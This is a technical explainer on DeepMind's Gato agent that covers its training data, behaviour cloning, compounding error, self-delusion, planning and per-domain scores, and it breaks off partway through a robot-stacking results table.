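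Gato's training run took about four days on 256 of Google's TPU v3 chips, which was cheap by the standards of large language models. *DeepMind's generalist AI, Gato*, a non-technical explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Lennart Heim's estimate that this much computing time would have cost about $50,000 on Google's cloud service. His estimate for PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time, was more than $11 million.

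### Prompts in the training data

Some tasks look identical at the start. Every Meta-World task uses the same simulated arm, with the same sensors and motors, so the first observation alone may not show whether the task is to open a drawer or press a button. Reed and colleagues addressed this with a technique from language models, rather than by giving the model a number for each task. Language models can pick up a task from examples placed before the text they are to continue.

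DeepMind added a prompt to the front of a quarter of the training sequences, taken from another episode in which the same agent performed the same task. Half of these prompts came from the end of the episode and so showed the goal, such as an open drawer. The other half came from a random point in the episode. Gato learned to use the prompts to predict the actions that followed, so DeepMind could later show it a demonstration of the task it was meant to perform.

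JAT works without prompts, and its results suggest that prompts may help a model identify its task. JAT usually identified the task from the observations. On Meta-World, however, it failed to learn a few tasks at all, including one that involves a basketball. Gallouédec and colleagues suspect that the model could not identify the task in these cases, but they left that explanation for later work to confirm.

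### Where the recordings came from

About 85.3% of Gato's training sequences came from control tasks and 14.7% from text and images. The table shows the control data. Each source's sampling weight is its share of all training sequences.

| Control data | Tasks | Sampling weight | Source of the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab (3D worlds seen in first person) | 254 | 9.35% | IMPALA agent |
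| Atari, standard games | 51 | 9.5% | Muesli agents |
| Atari, additional games | 28 | 10.0% | Muesli agents |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | 1 | 1.33% | Muesli agent |
| BabyAI (written instructions in a grid world) | 46 | 9.06% | Scripted bot |
| Control Suite, from body readings | 30 | 4.62% | D4PG agents |
| Control Suite, from images | 28 | 7.07% | MPO-based agents |
| Control Suite, with altered bodies | 52 | 6.08% | D4PG agents |
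| Meta-World (simulated arm) | 45 | 8.96% | MPO agent |
| Procgen (games with generated levels) | 16 | 5.34% | R2D2 agents |
| Modular RL (bodies with missing limbs) | 38 | 8.23% | D4PG agents |
| Manipulation Playground (simulated arm) | 4 | 1.68% | CRR agent |
| Block stacking, simulated and real | 2 | 2.66% | Agent from earlier DeepMind research |
| Playroom (simulated room) | 1 | 1.33% | Not described |

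IMPALA, Muesli, D4PG, MPO and R2D2 are reinforcement learning algorithms. In most cases, DeepMind trained an agent on a task and recorded part of its experience during training. For Atari, each Muesli agent trained for 200 million steps of its game. The DeepMind Lab recordings came from a single IMPALA agent, which had trained on 18 tasks and then played all 255 tasks in the collection without further training. Reed and colleagues kept one of the 255 tasks out of Gato's training data for a later test.

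Two sources did not learn by trial and error. The BabyAI bot follows rules its programmers wrote and has access to the full state of the grid, including parts Gato cannot observe. Gallouédec and colleagues point out that a model imitating this bot may therefore be unable to match its score. The CRR agent learned offline, from recordings of people controlling the arm.

Reed and colleagues sampled roughly evenly across domains, giving somewhat more weight to larger and better datasets. If they had sampled in proportion to dataset size, nearly all the training data would have come from simulated bodies. The standard Atari recordings come to about 1.3 billion tokens, and at a weight of 9.5% Gato trained on the equivalent of the whole set about 40 times. The Control Suite recordings with the most heavily altered bodies come to 791 billion tokens, and Gato trained on about 2% of them.

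The largest source of text was MassiveText, DeepMind's collection of web pages, books, news articles and code. It made up 6.7% of the training mix, or about 35 billion tokens, compared with roughly 300 billion for GPT-3. Web pages with their images made up another 4%. A final 4% came from six datasets of captioned images and questions about images. Each sequence drawn from these datasets combined five examples.

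An agent that learns by trial and error plays badly at first, and its early episodes end up in the recordings. Reed and colleagues removed them with a filter. For each task they estimated an expert return, the best performance that the agent kept up over a sustained period, and they kept only the episodes that earned at least 80% of it. To calculate it, they averaged the returns over every run of W consecutive episodes and took the highest average:

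expert return = max over j of (R_j + R_{j+1} + … + R_{j+W−1}) / W,

where R_j is the return of episode j, and W is a tenth of the recorded episodes or 1,000, whichever is smaller. If an agent's best run of episodes averaged 400 points, the filter dropped every episode below 320. The averaging prevents one lucky episode from setting the standard.

This filter resembles a test by Chen and colleagues, who used behavior cloning on only the best 10%, 25% or 40% of their data. A fixed percentage keeps the same share of episodes regardless of when the agent began to play well, while Reed and colleagues' threshold keeps most of them if the agent peaked early and few if it improved late.

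### Why Gato is not a Decision Transformer

Some early readers took Gato for a Decision Transformer. Both are transformers that learn offline from recorded observations and actions. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum explainer called the architecture "Decision Transformer-esque", but in a footnote to another comment on the page, the writer was unsure. The writer pointed to the return filter, which should be needed only if the model is too small to learn from both good and bad play, or if it does not take the reward as an input.

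Gato's timesteps contain observations, a separator and actions, but no reward or return-to-go. Lee and colleagues note that removing the return from a Decision Transformer, both as an input and as something to predict, leaves behaviour cloning. The model card, the paper's standard summary of the system, uses the same name for Gato's method. Reed and colleagues conditioned on return only in one fine-tuning test with the robot arm.

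A user therefore cannot choose how well Gato plays. Reed and colleagues set that level before training by deciding which episodes to keep. In effect, they distilled hundreds of specialists into one network by training it to copy the actions the specialists took in their better episodes. Rewards influenced Gato only through the specialists' training and the selection of episodes.

Filtering episodes by return can still select lucky ones. In the earlier example, a safe action always yields 5, while a gamble yields 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. There are 500 recordings of each. Suppose the agent always played safe in its best period, so the expert return is 5 and the threshold is 4. The filter keeps all 500 safe episodes and about 50 lucky gambles. A model that clones these will gamble about 9% of the time, although gambling is always a mistake. This is still much better than the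 return-conditioned model, which gambled every time when conditioned on a return of 10. The filter does better because its threshold depends on an average return that the agent actually achieved.

Calling Gato a Decision Transformer also led to a mistaken argument about what it had learned. In a LessWrong thread on the paper by Reed and colleagues, one participant objected that Gato could not simulate the results of different actions before choosing one. Another replied that "a Decision Transformer like Gato" had already learned to do this through a great deal of one-step prediction. But Gato was trained to predict only words and actions, because the mask removed any penalty for wrong predictions about what the world would do next. The network may still represent some consequences internally, since anticipating where a ball will land helps to predict where an expert will move the paddle.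 Training required this only as far as it helped Gato copy the expert's next move.

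## How a next-token predictor is run as an agent, and where this fails

Gato's network only computes probabilities for the next token. To make it play a game or move an arm, DeepMind ran it inside a program that supplies observations, draws tokens from the network's probabilities, and sends the resulting actions to the game or the robot. In training, every earlier action in the sequence came from a demonstrator, but when Gato is in control, the earlier actions are its own.

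### The control loop

By default, Reed and colleagues began each control run with a prompt, the first 1,024 tokens of a successful demonstration of the task. The program then repeated four steps:

1. The environment returns an observation. The program converts it into tokens and adds them to the sequence, followed by a separator.
2. The network computes probabilities for the next token, and the program draws one and adds it to the sequence. It does this once for each part of the action, so a game controller might need one token and a robot with three motors three.
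3. The program turns these tokens back into an action by reversing the conversion used in training. Token 32768, for example, becomes a torque of about 0.5.
4. The environment carries out the action and returns a new observation.

Gato's context window holds only 1,024 tokens, so new timesteps push out old ones. In a game where the window fits about 46 timesteps, none of the demonstration remains once Gato has played that many of its own. Reed and colleagues partly made up for this with Transformer-XL, a technique that stores intermediate results from earlier parts of the sequence so that the network can still use them. They found that it helped, although they had not used it in training.

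### Running on a real robot

A simulated game can pause while Gato chooses an action, but a real robot arm and the blocks around it keep moving. DeepMind's block-stacking robot needs a new command every 0.05 seconds. The full procedure was too slow for this, so Reed and colleagues made two changes.

DeepMind first cut Gato's memory to a single timestep. The robot has two cameras, each producing a 128 by 128 pixel image, and the images alone take 128 tokens per timestep, so even the full window would have held no more than seven timesteps. A single timestep shows where a block is, but not whether it is sliding, because that requires comparing images from different times. It also leaves no room for a demonstration, though this probably mattered little, because every robot recording in the main training data had the same goal of putting the red block on the blue one.

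The other change was to draw all parts of an action at once. A command to this arm has five parts, four for motion and one for the gripper, and drawing them in turn takes five passes through the network. Reed and colleagues replaced the action tokens in the network's input with zeros during training, so that it learned to predict each part without seeing the others. A single pass then gave the probabilities for all five.

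Drawing the parts of an action independently saves time, but the parts can no longer depend on one another. Suppose half the demonstrators approach a block from the front left and half from the back right. A model that draws the parts in turn can draw "front" and then give "left" a high probability. If it draws them independently, half of its choices will be front right or back left, which no demonstrator used.

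Even with both changes, the 1.2-billion-weight network took about 0.01 seconds too long per decision on the robot's graphics card, which works out to roughly 17 decisions a second instead of 20.

### Small errors that build up

Suppose a model copies its demonstrator well, choosing a wrong action on only 1% of steps. The chance that it makes no mistakes in a 100-step run is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In a 400-step run, the length of the robot's 20-second episodes, the chance is under 2%.

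Many errors are harmless, but some lead to situations missing from the training data. If a model learns to drive from recordings of a good driver, almost all its examples show the car in the middle of the lane. A small steering error moves the car towards the kerb, where the model has few examples, so another error becomes more likely. Researchers call this compounding error.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage that grows with the square of the task's length. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the bound is

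J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost, T is the number of steps, and ε is the chance that the learner makes a mistake in a situation the expert would encounter. The square arises because a longer task gives the learner more chances to slip and also more steps that a slip can spoil. Suppose that a slip ruins every step from then on. With a 1% chance of slipping, the learner loses about half a step on average in a 10-step task and about 37 steps in a 100-step task. Making the task ten times longer has increased the loss about 70 times.

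The remedy that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed is to collect data where the learner actually goes. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. It then runs that policy, records the situations it reaches, and asks the expert what it would have done in each. These answers join the training data, a new policy learns from the whole collection, and the process repeats. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

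J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant.

Here ε is the error rate in situations that the learned policies reach, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to T. In Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle among Gato's tasks, one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so u can include the loss from every remaining step. In tests by Ross and colleagues, DAgger outperformed earlier methods on both a kart-racing game, where the expert was a human, and Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a near-optimal planning program.

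DAgger needs an expert available during training, but Gato learned only from stored recordings. Most of its demonstrators were programs, so DeepMind could in principle have run them again to see what they would have done in the situations Gato reached. Reed and colleagues mention training with live expert feedback but left it for later. Filtering out low-scoring episodes may even have made compounding error worse, because it probably removed many of the recordings in which an agent got into serious trouble, including any that showed a partial recovery.

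Researchers often judge a language model by its loss on held-out data, which it did not see in training. In the paper's model card, Reed and colleagues write that they did not report this loss for Gato because it did not correlate well with the return the model earned on held-out tasks. They do not explain the mismatch, but compounding error would produce one. The loss measures how well the model predicts in situations the demonstrator reached, but when the model acts, its own errors can lead it into other situations, which also affect its return. The loss also counts every action equally, even if a run depends on only a few of them. DeepMind therefore had to measure Gato's performance by running it, 50 times on each simulated task.

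### When the errors are less serious, and when they are worse

More recent theory suggests that the quadratic bound is often too pessimistic for a model trained as Gato was. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss that language models use, and bounded how far the learner's whole runs can differ from the expert's instead of adding up separate mistakes. They proved that the number of demonstrations needed does not have to grow with the length of the task, as long as the total reward stays on a fixed scale and the learner uses one policy throughout. If every step can add a reward of up to 1, the learner's shortfall in reward grows in proportion to the length, which researchers had previously proved only for methods like DAgger.

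Foster and colleagues also tested this with a simulated walking body and the Atari game BeamRider. When they lengthened the tasks, the gap between learner and expert did not grow, and in BeamRider it shrank slightly.

However, the proof assumes that the learner could represent the expert's policy exactly. This is false for at least one of Gato's data sources, the BabyAI bot, which has information that Gato lacks, so no rule based on Gato's observations always matches the bot's choices. The results are also weaker for experts that act partly at random. With such experts and a reward at every step, the quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

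Continuous actions can cause more trouble than discrete ones, because a model can choose exactly the right button but will nearly always output a torque that is slightly off. If a deviation grows by 5% at each step, it will be about 130 times as large after 100 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for a broad class of learning algorithms, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, and that longer demonstrations do not help.

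*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out that results like those of Foster and colleagues do not carry over to continuous control, because they would require the learner to match the expert's action probabilities more exactly than is feasible with continuous actions. The paper's two remedies are action chunking, in which the policy chooses several consecutive actions at once, and exploratory data collection, which adds deliberate disturbances to the demonstrations so that the recordings show how the expert corrects for them.

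Gato falls somewhere between the discrete and continuous cases. It is trained with the logarithmic loss to choose among 1,024 bins, so its actions are formally discrete, but neighbouring bins stand for slightly different torques, and it can still be slightly off at almost every step. The results showing that errors grow exponentially describe the worst case. Some bodies settle back after a small push, and the walking task that Foster and colleagues tested also has continuous actions.

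### Mistaking its own actions for evidence

Copying the recordings more accurately reduces compounding error, but even a model that predicts them perfectly has another problem, which *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls self-delusion. Scott Reed and Nando de Freitas, two leaders of the Gato project, also worked on that paper.

Suppose a robot arm faces one of two equally common tasks, opening a drawer on its left or pressing a button on its right, and nothing in the camera image shows which. The demonstrators knew their task and moved towards the matching object 90% of the time. If a demonstrator moves left, the chance that the task is the drawer is

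(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

A model that has learned the recordings perfectly will continue the sequence accordingly, and as a prediction about demonstrators this is correct.

Now the model controls the arm. It gives left and right a probability of 0.5 each, and the program samples left. The choice was random, so the chance that the task is the drawer is still 50%. But "left" is now in the sequence, as if a demonstrator had chosen it, and the model continues as if the drawer were 90% likely. If the next image is equally uninformative, the probability of left again is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After two moves to the left, the model's predictions imply an almost 99% chance that the task is the drawer, although neither image showed which task was correct. In about half of all runs, the model will pursue the wrong task.

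The model mistakenly treats an intervention, its own action, as evidence about the task. A barometer that points to "rain" is evidence of rain because the air pressure moved the needle. If someone pushes the needle to "rain" by hand, its position is not evidence about the weather. Similarly, a demonstrator's action is evidence about the task because the demonstrator knew the task when choosing it, whereas the model chose its action without that knowledge.

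Ortega and colleagues write an intervention as do(a), in notation from the study of causes. For a task θ, an action a and the observation o that follows it, the two calculations are

as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

as an intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The symbol ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The second formula leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that a demonstrator would have chosen the action, but keeps the evidence from the action's result.

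The two formulas can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a move towards the matching object brings a signal of progress 75% of the time, and a move towards the wrong one 25% of the time. The model moves left and gets no signal. The second formula lowers the chance that the task is the drawer from 50% to 25%. The first raises it to 75%, because it counts the model's own arbitrary move as evidence, and this outweighs the missing signal.

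Ortega and colleagues simulated a similar case with five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The simulated expert knew the best machine and chose it 60% of the time. An imitator then played 20 rounds without knowing which machine was best. When it treated its past choices as evidence, it settled on the best machine in one run of three and mostly played a bad one in the other two. When it treated them as interventions, it tried several machines first and then mostly played the best one in all three runs. Three runs are only an illustration, but the formulas predict this pattern.

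The error also affects return conditioning. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a goal is an action, but a model conditioned on the goal treats it as information about the situation. For example, it treats a requested return of 10 as evidence that the run will be lucky.

### How Gato avoids some of this

The problem is small when the task is clear from the observations. Atari games look so different from one another that a mistaken button press is unlikely to make one resemble another. The problem matters most when tasks use the same robot body and scene, as in Meta-World.

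Reed and colleagues, citing Ortega and colleagues, give self-delusion as a reason for prompting Gato with a successful demonstration when the task is ambiguous. The prompt is real evidence of the task because its actions came from an agent trained on that task. In the drawer-and-button example, a prompt with five moves to the left raises the probability of the drawer to 99.998%. If Gato then makes one stray move to the right, the probability stays above 99.98%.

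Prompting works only while the demonstration stays within the model's context window. In preliminary tests, Reed and colleagues found that different ways of constructing the prompt gave very similar results, which they attributed to the short window. A prompt also comes from a different episode. It can show that the task is to find a ball, but if the ball's position changes between episodes, it does not show where the ball is now, even if the demonstrator knew the position each time.

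Ortega and colleagues propose a more thorough remedy called counterfactual teaching. During training, the model samples its own action, and the run continues from that action. The expert, which knows the task, then shows what it would have done, and the loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's choice. The model therefore learns what to do after its own actions, which carry no information about the task. DAgger uses a similar procedure to correct errors that arise from copying the expert imperfectly, so a learner that could copy exactly would gain little from it. Counterfactual teaching addresses self-delusion, which would remain however large the model or the dataset.

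Gato could not learn this way from stored recordings. If the model samples an action other than the recorded one, the recording does not show what would have happened next, and another recording that begins with that action may come from a different task. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem that requires assumptions about what the demonstrators knew.

### Training a predictor on its own actions

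Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tested whether further training on a model's own actions reduces self-delusion. They built a game in which the player opens a padlock by setting 15 switches. Ten switches have the same correct setting in every game, and the correct settings of the other five change. The experts in the training data always knew the code, so they never had to try a switch twice. A small transformer trained on these games learned that once an expert has set the switches, the lock opens. When it played the game itself, it had to guess the five settings that change, but it still predicted that the lock would open.

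Douglas and colleagues measured the gap between the model's predicted chance of success and the true chance, using a quantity that is zero when the two agree. They then trained the model further on games it had played itself, labelled as failures when it did not find the code, and the gap fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of correct solutions rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the training mainly corrected the model's predictions about its own play. A model that learned only from random play solved almost none of the games.

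They also identified a related failure, predictor-policy incoherence, which concerns the model's own future moves rather than a hidden fact about the task. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Choosing three diamonds always wins. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the later choices, and any other sequence loses.

Suppose the training data come from players who choose at random. A player who starts with a diamond wins only one time in four, because two more diamonds have to follow. A player who starts with a heart wins one time in two. Only a third of the winning games therefore start with a diamond. A model asked to win chooses its first card as if a random player were going to finish the game, so it starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would then choose the other two diamonds and be certain to win.

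Repeated training on the model's own winning games removes the error. After the first round, half of the games start with a diamond, then two thirds, then four fifths. Douglas and colleagues proved that this process approaches the best policy in any win-or-lose game with a finite number of states, actions and steps, as long as the original players sometimes tried every action.

Gato's return filter has much the same effect as an instruction to win, though Gato received no such instruction. Copying only the winning games of random players gives exactly the policy that starts with a diamond a third of the time. Gato's demonstrators were specialists rather than random players, so the effect was probably much smaller. The filter could still have favoured safe openings over better ones that the specialists had not yet learned to turn into wins.

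Douglas and colleagues also trained a model on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses and had it play to win against a random opponent. It averaged 0.71 when it moved first, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5. After two rounds of training on its own games, the average rose to 0.83. Their measure of incoherence did not fall steadily as the score rose, which is consistent with their theory because it guarantees improvement only in the long run.

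These experiments used very small models in simple games, and Douglas and colleagues leave tests on full-scale language models to later work. Their argument does not depend on model size, because both failures occur even in a model that predicts its data perfectly. In their language example, a model is asked who wrote a paper and outputs a guess, "Maxwell". The guess becomes part of the text the model must continue, so it then writes as if Maxwell were the author. They suggest that training language models on their own outputs produces better assistants partly because it reduces such errors. They also raise the possibility of deliberately leaving some of the errors in place to limit what a dangerous model could do.

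### Whether Gato looks ahead

An early objection to Gato was that it does not simulate the results of different actions. This is true of its control loop, which samples one action and sends it without comparing it with any other. Some critics concluded that Gato only mimics, and that a larger version would owe most of its ability to its demonstrators.

Gato can still have some success at tasks that require foresight. Reed and colleagues describe Sokoban as a puzzle that requires planning ahead because some moves cannot be undone, and Gato's score was 68% of the way from random play to its demonstrator's. We can't tell from the score alone whether its network computes something like a plan as it predicts the next move or recognises arrangements of boxes that it has learned to handle.

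*A Generalist Dynamics Model for Control* tests what explicit lookahead can add to Gato's architecture. Its network also learned to predict observations and rewards, so the researchers could use the same weights as either a policy or a simulator.

Their planner works much like the Trajectory Transformer's, carrying out the first action of the best predicted sequence and then planning again. But it draws its candidate sequences at random, perhaps 64 or 128 at a time, instead of having the network generate them, so it can evaluate actions that no demonstrator took.

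The researchers trained the network on up to 10,000 randomly generated bodies, each a chain of parts with 4 to 20 movable joints, then tested it on ten new ones. With planning, the larger of two networks earned roughly half the best possible return. The same weights showed no significant ability to control the new bodies when used as a policy, even though the policy, unlike the planner, received a demonstration of optimal movement. A policy trained on only one body earned about 80% of the best return on that body, so neither the network's size nor the quality of the data explains the failure.

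A likely reason is that the laws of motion vary less between bodies than the best way of moving does. Some bodies did best by walking like a centipede and others by rolling. A policy has to produce the kind of movement that suits a new body, while a simulator only has to predict how its joints will respond. The researchers also suggest that trying many random actions makes the planner less likely to get stuck on one wrong prediction.

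On a simulated humanoid, random action sequences rarely contained a good movement. When the network's own policy suggested actions and the planner tried variations on them, the results were better than with either the policy or the planner alone.

Planning helped only where the training data were close enough to the new case. After training on 80 varied environments, none of them much like balancing a pole on a cart, the network could not balance the pole without further training. But it needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer recordings to learn the task than an untrained copy did. All of these experiments used readings from the simulated bodies, not images.

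Planning was also very slow. A network with 77 million weights, about a fifteenth of Gato's size, predicted about 500 tokens a second on one processor core, and in extreme cases a single decision took tens of seconds. The block-stacking robot has 0.05 seconds for each action. At that speed, the network would predict only 25 tokens in that time, which is less than two timesteps of a simple simulated body.

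These results show that Gato's design can support planning, but not that Gato itself had learned to predict the results of its actions. A general formula makes the difference clear. For everything that has happened so far, h, the probability of an action a followed by an observation o is

P(a, o | h) = P(a | h) × P(o | h, a).

The first factor on the right is a policy and the second is a model of the world. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) treats both as parts of one joint distribution, which a single network can learn. DeepMind masked the loss so that Gato was trained only on the first factor, except where the observations were text. Zhu notes that a policy can still contain some implicit knowledge of the world, because choosing well often depends on it.

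Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps, its choices are enough to reconstruct an approximate model of its environment. Suppose someone wants to know how often a lever opens a door. They let the agent choose between two goals, having the door open on more than seven of ten pulls or on seven at most. Each goal requires a different first move, so that move reveals the agent's choice. A capable agent will choose the goal it is more likely to achieve. The person can then estimate how often the lever works by changing the number seven and noting where the agent's choice switches. The estimates are more accurate when the agent is more capable and can handle longer goals.

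The theorem assumes that the agent can observe the full state of its environment, that there are finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the environment's rules never change. The agent must also accept every goal in a large family and come within a fixed margin of the best possible chance of achieving each one. An agent that is good only at reaching immediate goals need not contain a world model.

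Gato does not meet these conditions. It often sees only part of its surroundings, and a user can give it a new goal only through a prompt, which its short context window made unreliable. The theorem therefore leaves open whether Gato contained a world model. But it counts against the critics' assumption that a system trained by imitation must remain a mimic. Such a system would have to contain a world model if it became good enough at a wide range of long tasks in the kind of environment the theorem covers, whether or not its developers had trained it to predict observations.

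## What Gato could do on the tasks it was trained on

DeepMind's headline result was that Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of its 604 tasks. On this scale, 0 is a policy that acts at random and 100 is the expert, meaning the agent that produced the recordings for that task. If G is Gato's average return over its 50 runs, R the random policy's return and E the expert's, then

expert score = 100 × (G − R) / (E − R).

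In a game where random play earns 200 points and the expert earns 1,000, Gato would need 600 points to score 50.

Gato only had to get halfway from random play to the expert's score for a task to count among the 450, and nearly all the experts were programs. Some news reports described a much stronger result. Malay Mail (2022) wrote that on 450 tasks Gato "outperforms an expert in more than half of cases", and the AI news site ActuIA wrote that it would be better than human experts on them.

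The total of 604 is also slightly misleading, because it includes eight datasets that have no expert to compare with. *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks*, a newsletter article, divides the total into 595 simulated control tasks, one task on a real robot, seven datasets that combine images and language, and the text collection MassiveText. Counting only the simulated tasks raises the share above 50 only slightly, from about 74.5% to 75.6%.

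The count of 450 tasks on which Gato passed 50 depends heavily on the mix of tasks. DeepMind Lab supplies 254 of the 595 tasks, and Gato averaged 91.4 there. If it passed 50 on all 254, it did so on about 200 of the other 341, or a little under 60%.

### What a score of 100 means

A score of 100 means Gato did as well as the agent it copied, and some of these agents were much better than others. In DeepMind Lab, the expert had trained on only 18 of the levels, which have a new map in each episode. The other 237 are hand-built, and an agent trained on them would probably have set a higher standard. The hand-built maps also stay almost the same between episodes, with changes mainly to details such as wall colours and lighting, so Gato could do well by learning routes it had seen many times.

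BabyAI's standard was harder to match because it was set by a scripted bot with information that Gato lacks, but Gato still averaged 93.2. Its success rate fell below 80% on only three of the 46 levels. On BossLevel, the most difficult, it succeeded 75% of the time. Two earlier systems, each trained on a million demonstrations of that level alone, reached 77% and 90%.

An extreme example of a weak expert comes from the open-source model JAT. In the Atari game Asterix, the expert that Gallouédec and colleagues used averaged about 3,700 points, while another agent, R2D2, had reached 999,153. A model could score 100 relative to that expert with less than half a percent of R2D2's points.

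Expert scores therefore measure how much of its demonstrators' skill Gato preserved. A program that stored every demonstrator and ran the right one for each task would score 100 on every task. The forum essay *Gato's Generalisation* describes Gato as no more general than the collection of experts behind it, but grants that it showed how many tasks can be distilled into one network. That seems right for the training tasks. Evidence that Gato is more general than that has to come from tasks it had not seen.

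### Scores by domain

Reed and colleagues published average scores for twelve domains, which together contain 542 tasks.

| Domain | Tasks | Average expert score |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 46 | 93.2 |
| DeepMind Lab | 254 | 91.4 |
| Meta-World | 45 | 87.0 |
| Manipulation Playground | 4 | 83.8 |
| Sokoban | 1 | 68.0 |
| Control Suite, from body readings | 30 | 63.6 |
| Modular RL | 38 | 62.9 |
| Procgen | 16 | 60.8 |
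| Block stacking, simulated | 1 | 58.0 |
| Atari, additional games | 28 | 57.8 |
| Atari, standard games | 51 | 30.9 |
| Control Suite, from images | 28 | 26.3 |

The average of the twelve figures is about 65. If every task counts equally, it rises to about 76, because DeepMind Lab then makes up nearly half of the total. Without DeepMind Lab it is 62.

Domain averages can hide large differences between tasks. In the Control Suite, where Gato moves simulated bodies, it scored above 80 on 18 of the 30 tasks that supply body readings, between 50 and 80 on three, and below 50 on nine. Its Meta-World scores were more even. Of the 45 tasks, 44 were above 50 and 35 were above 80, but only three were above 90.

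Gato scored much lower in the Control Suite when it received images, with 26.3 compared to 63.6 without them. Some of the drop is probably because it had to work out the positions and speeds of the joints from the images. But the two scores are not measured against the same standard, because different agents produced the two sets of recordings.

A few very high or low scores can also distort an average. JAT's mean score on Atari was 31.1, almost the same as Gato's. When Gallouédec and colleagues averaged only the middle half of the results, JAT's Atari score fell to 14.1 and its BabyAI score rose from 86.2 to 99.0. Gato's Atari average may likewise depend heavily on a few games.

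*Deepmind*, a news article in The Decoder about the announcement, said that Gato solved many tasks but none of them really well. That is too harsh a description of its results on BabyAI, where it performed nearly as well as a bot that had better information, but it is fair for most of the other domains, especially Atari.

### Atari, and what sharing a network cost

Gato matched or beat the average human score in 23 of the 51 standard Atari games, and more than doubled it in 11. It could do this with an expert score of only 30.9 because the demonstrators often played far better than people do.

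Reed and colleagues also trained a network of the same size on these 51 games alone, and it beat the average human in 44 of them. In the other seven, the agents whose recorded play it learned from had scored below the human average.

The specialist learned the games well by behaviour cloning with 1.18 billion weights, so something about training on the full mixture made Gato worse at them. Reed and colleagues thought the likely problem was capacity, because the network had to fit hundreds of other tasks into the same weights. They suggested that a larger Gato might do better.

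Another possible cause is interference between tasks. All the tasks share the same weights, so a training step that improves the predictions for one task can make them worse for another. More weights would not necessarily fix this. The specialist was also trained only on these games, whereas they made up just 9.5% of Gato's training sequences. But Gato went through the recordings about 40 times, so too little training on the games is probably not the whole explanation.

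Kong, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer*, measured interference directly. They trained Decision Transformers on varying numbers of simulated control tasks. Like Gato, these models could receive part of a demonstration as a prompt. As the number of tasks rose from 10 to 160, the average score fell from 82.4 to 61.5 for a model with 1.5 million weights and from 88.2 to 71.7 for one with 173 million.

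Kong and colleagues tested whether the tasks required conflicting changes to the network's weights by comparing the change that would help each task with the combined change for all of them. Agreement fell quickly as the number of tasks rose to about 40, then levelled off. Larger networks helped at first, but the gains were negligible beyond 20 million weights.

They then divided the tasks into groups and gave each group its own additional weights, called an expert. The experts trained separately, and a small network called a router learned to combine their outputs. This system had 174 million weights in total and scored 78.2 on 160 tasks, compared with 71.7 for an ordinary model of the same size. Dividing the tasks at random worked nearly as well, scoring 76.7. But the same design scored 71.9 when the researchers trained it all at once without assigning tasks to experts, so the extra weights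 helped only when each set had fewer tasks to learn.

This is evidence against relying on size alone, but it isn't conclusive for Gato. The 160 tasks all involved simulated bodies and robot arms, a much narrower range than Gato's. Lee, Nachum and colleagues had also found that their model for 41 Atari games kept improving up to 200 million weights, the largest size they tried. The two explanations also overlap, since a larger network may have more capacity to keep tasks separate.

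JAT is less than a sixth of Gato's size and did about as well on Atari, which suggests that size may not be the main limit. It did worse on BabyAI, with 86.2, and much worse on Meta-World, with 62.8. However, Gallouédec and colleagues measured JAT against their own experts and had to estimate the scores for random play. They urge great caution in making the comparison.

Reed and colleagues trained a second specialist, with 79 million weights (about a fifteenth of Gato's), on all 50 Meta-World tasks. They trained a separate agent on each task by reinforcement learning, then distilled recordings of those agents into the specialist. It succeeded 96.6% of the time on average, which they believed was the first result near 100% for a single agent on this benchmark.

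Gato's 87.0 on Meta-World is an expert score, not a success rate, and it covers 45 tasks, so it is not directly comparable with the specialist's figure. Gato also had access to the physics simulator's internal state, an advantage the specialist lacked. At least on these tasks, a small network was enough when it was trained on nothing else.

### Stacking objects with a real robot

Gato's real-robot test came from *Beyond Pick-and-Place* (Lee, Devin and colleagues, 2021). The arm has 20 seconds to put a red object on top of a blue one, with a green object in the way. The stack must still be standing at the end, so an attempt doesn't count if the red object only passes over the blue one and falls off.

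The test uses five groups of three objects, many with shapes that make them difficult to stack. In group 1, the gripper slips if it closes on the sloping sides of the red object, and the blue one can easily roll. In group 2, the robot may have to use the red object to tip the blue one onto another side before it can stack anything. Group 4 contains fairly ordinary blocks, and in group 5 the red object is almost a cylinder.

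Reed and colleagues compared Gato with BC-IMP, a network that Lee, Devin and colleagues had trained only for stacking, by behaviour cloning on successful attempts. The test had two versions, one with the shapes left out of the training data and one with them included. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Group | Gato, unseen shapes | BC-IMP, unseen shapes | Gato, seen shapes | BC-IMP, seen shapes |
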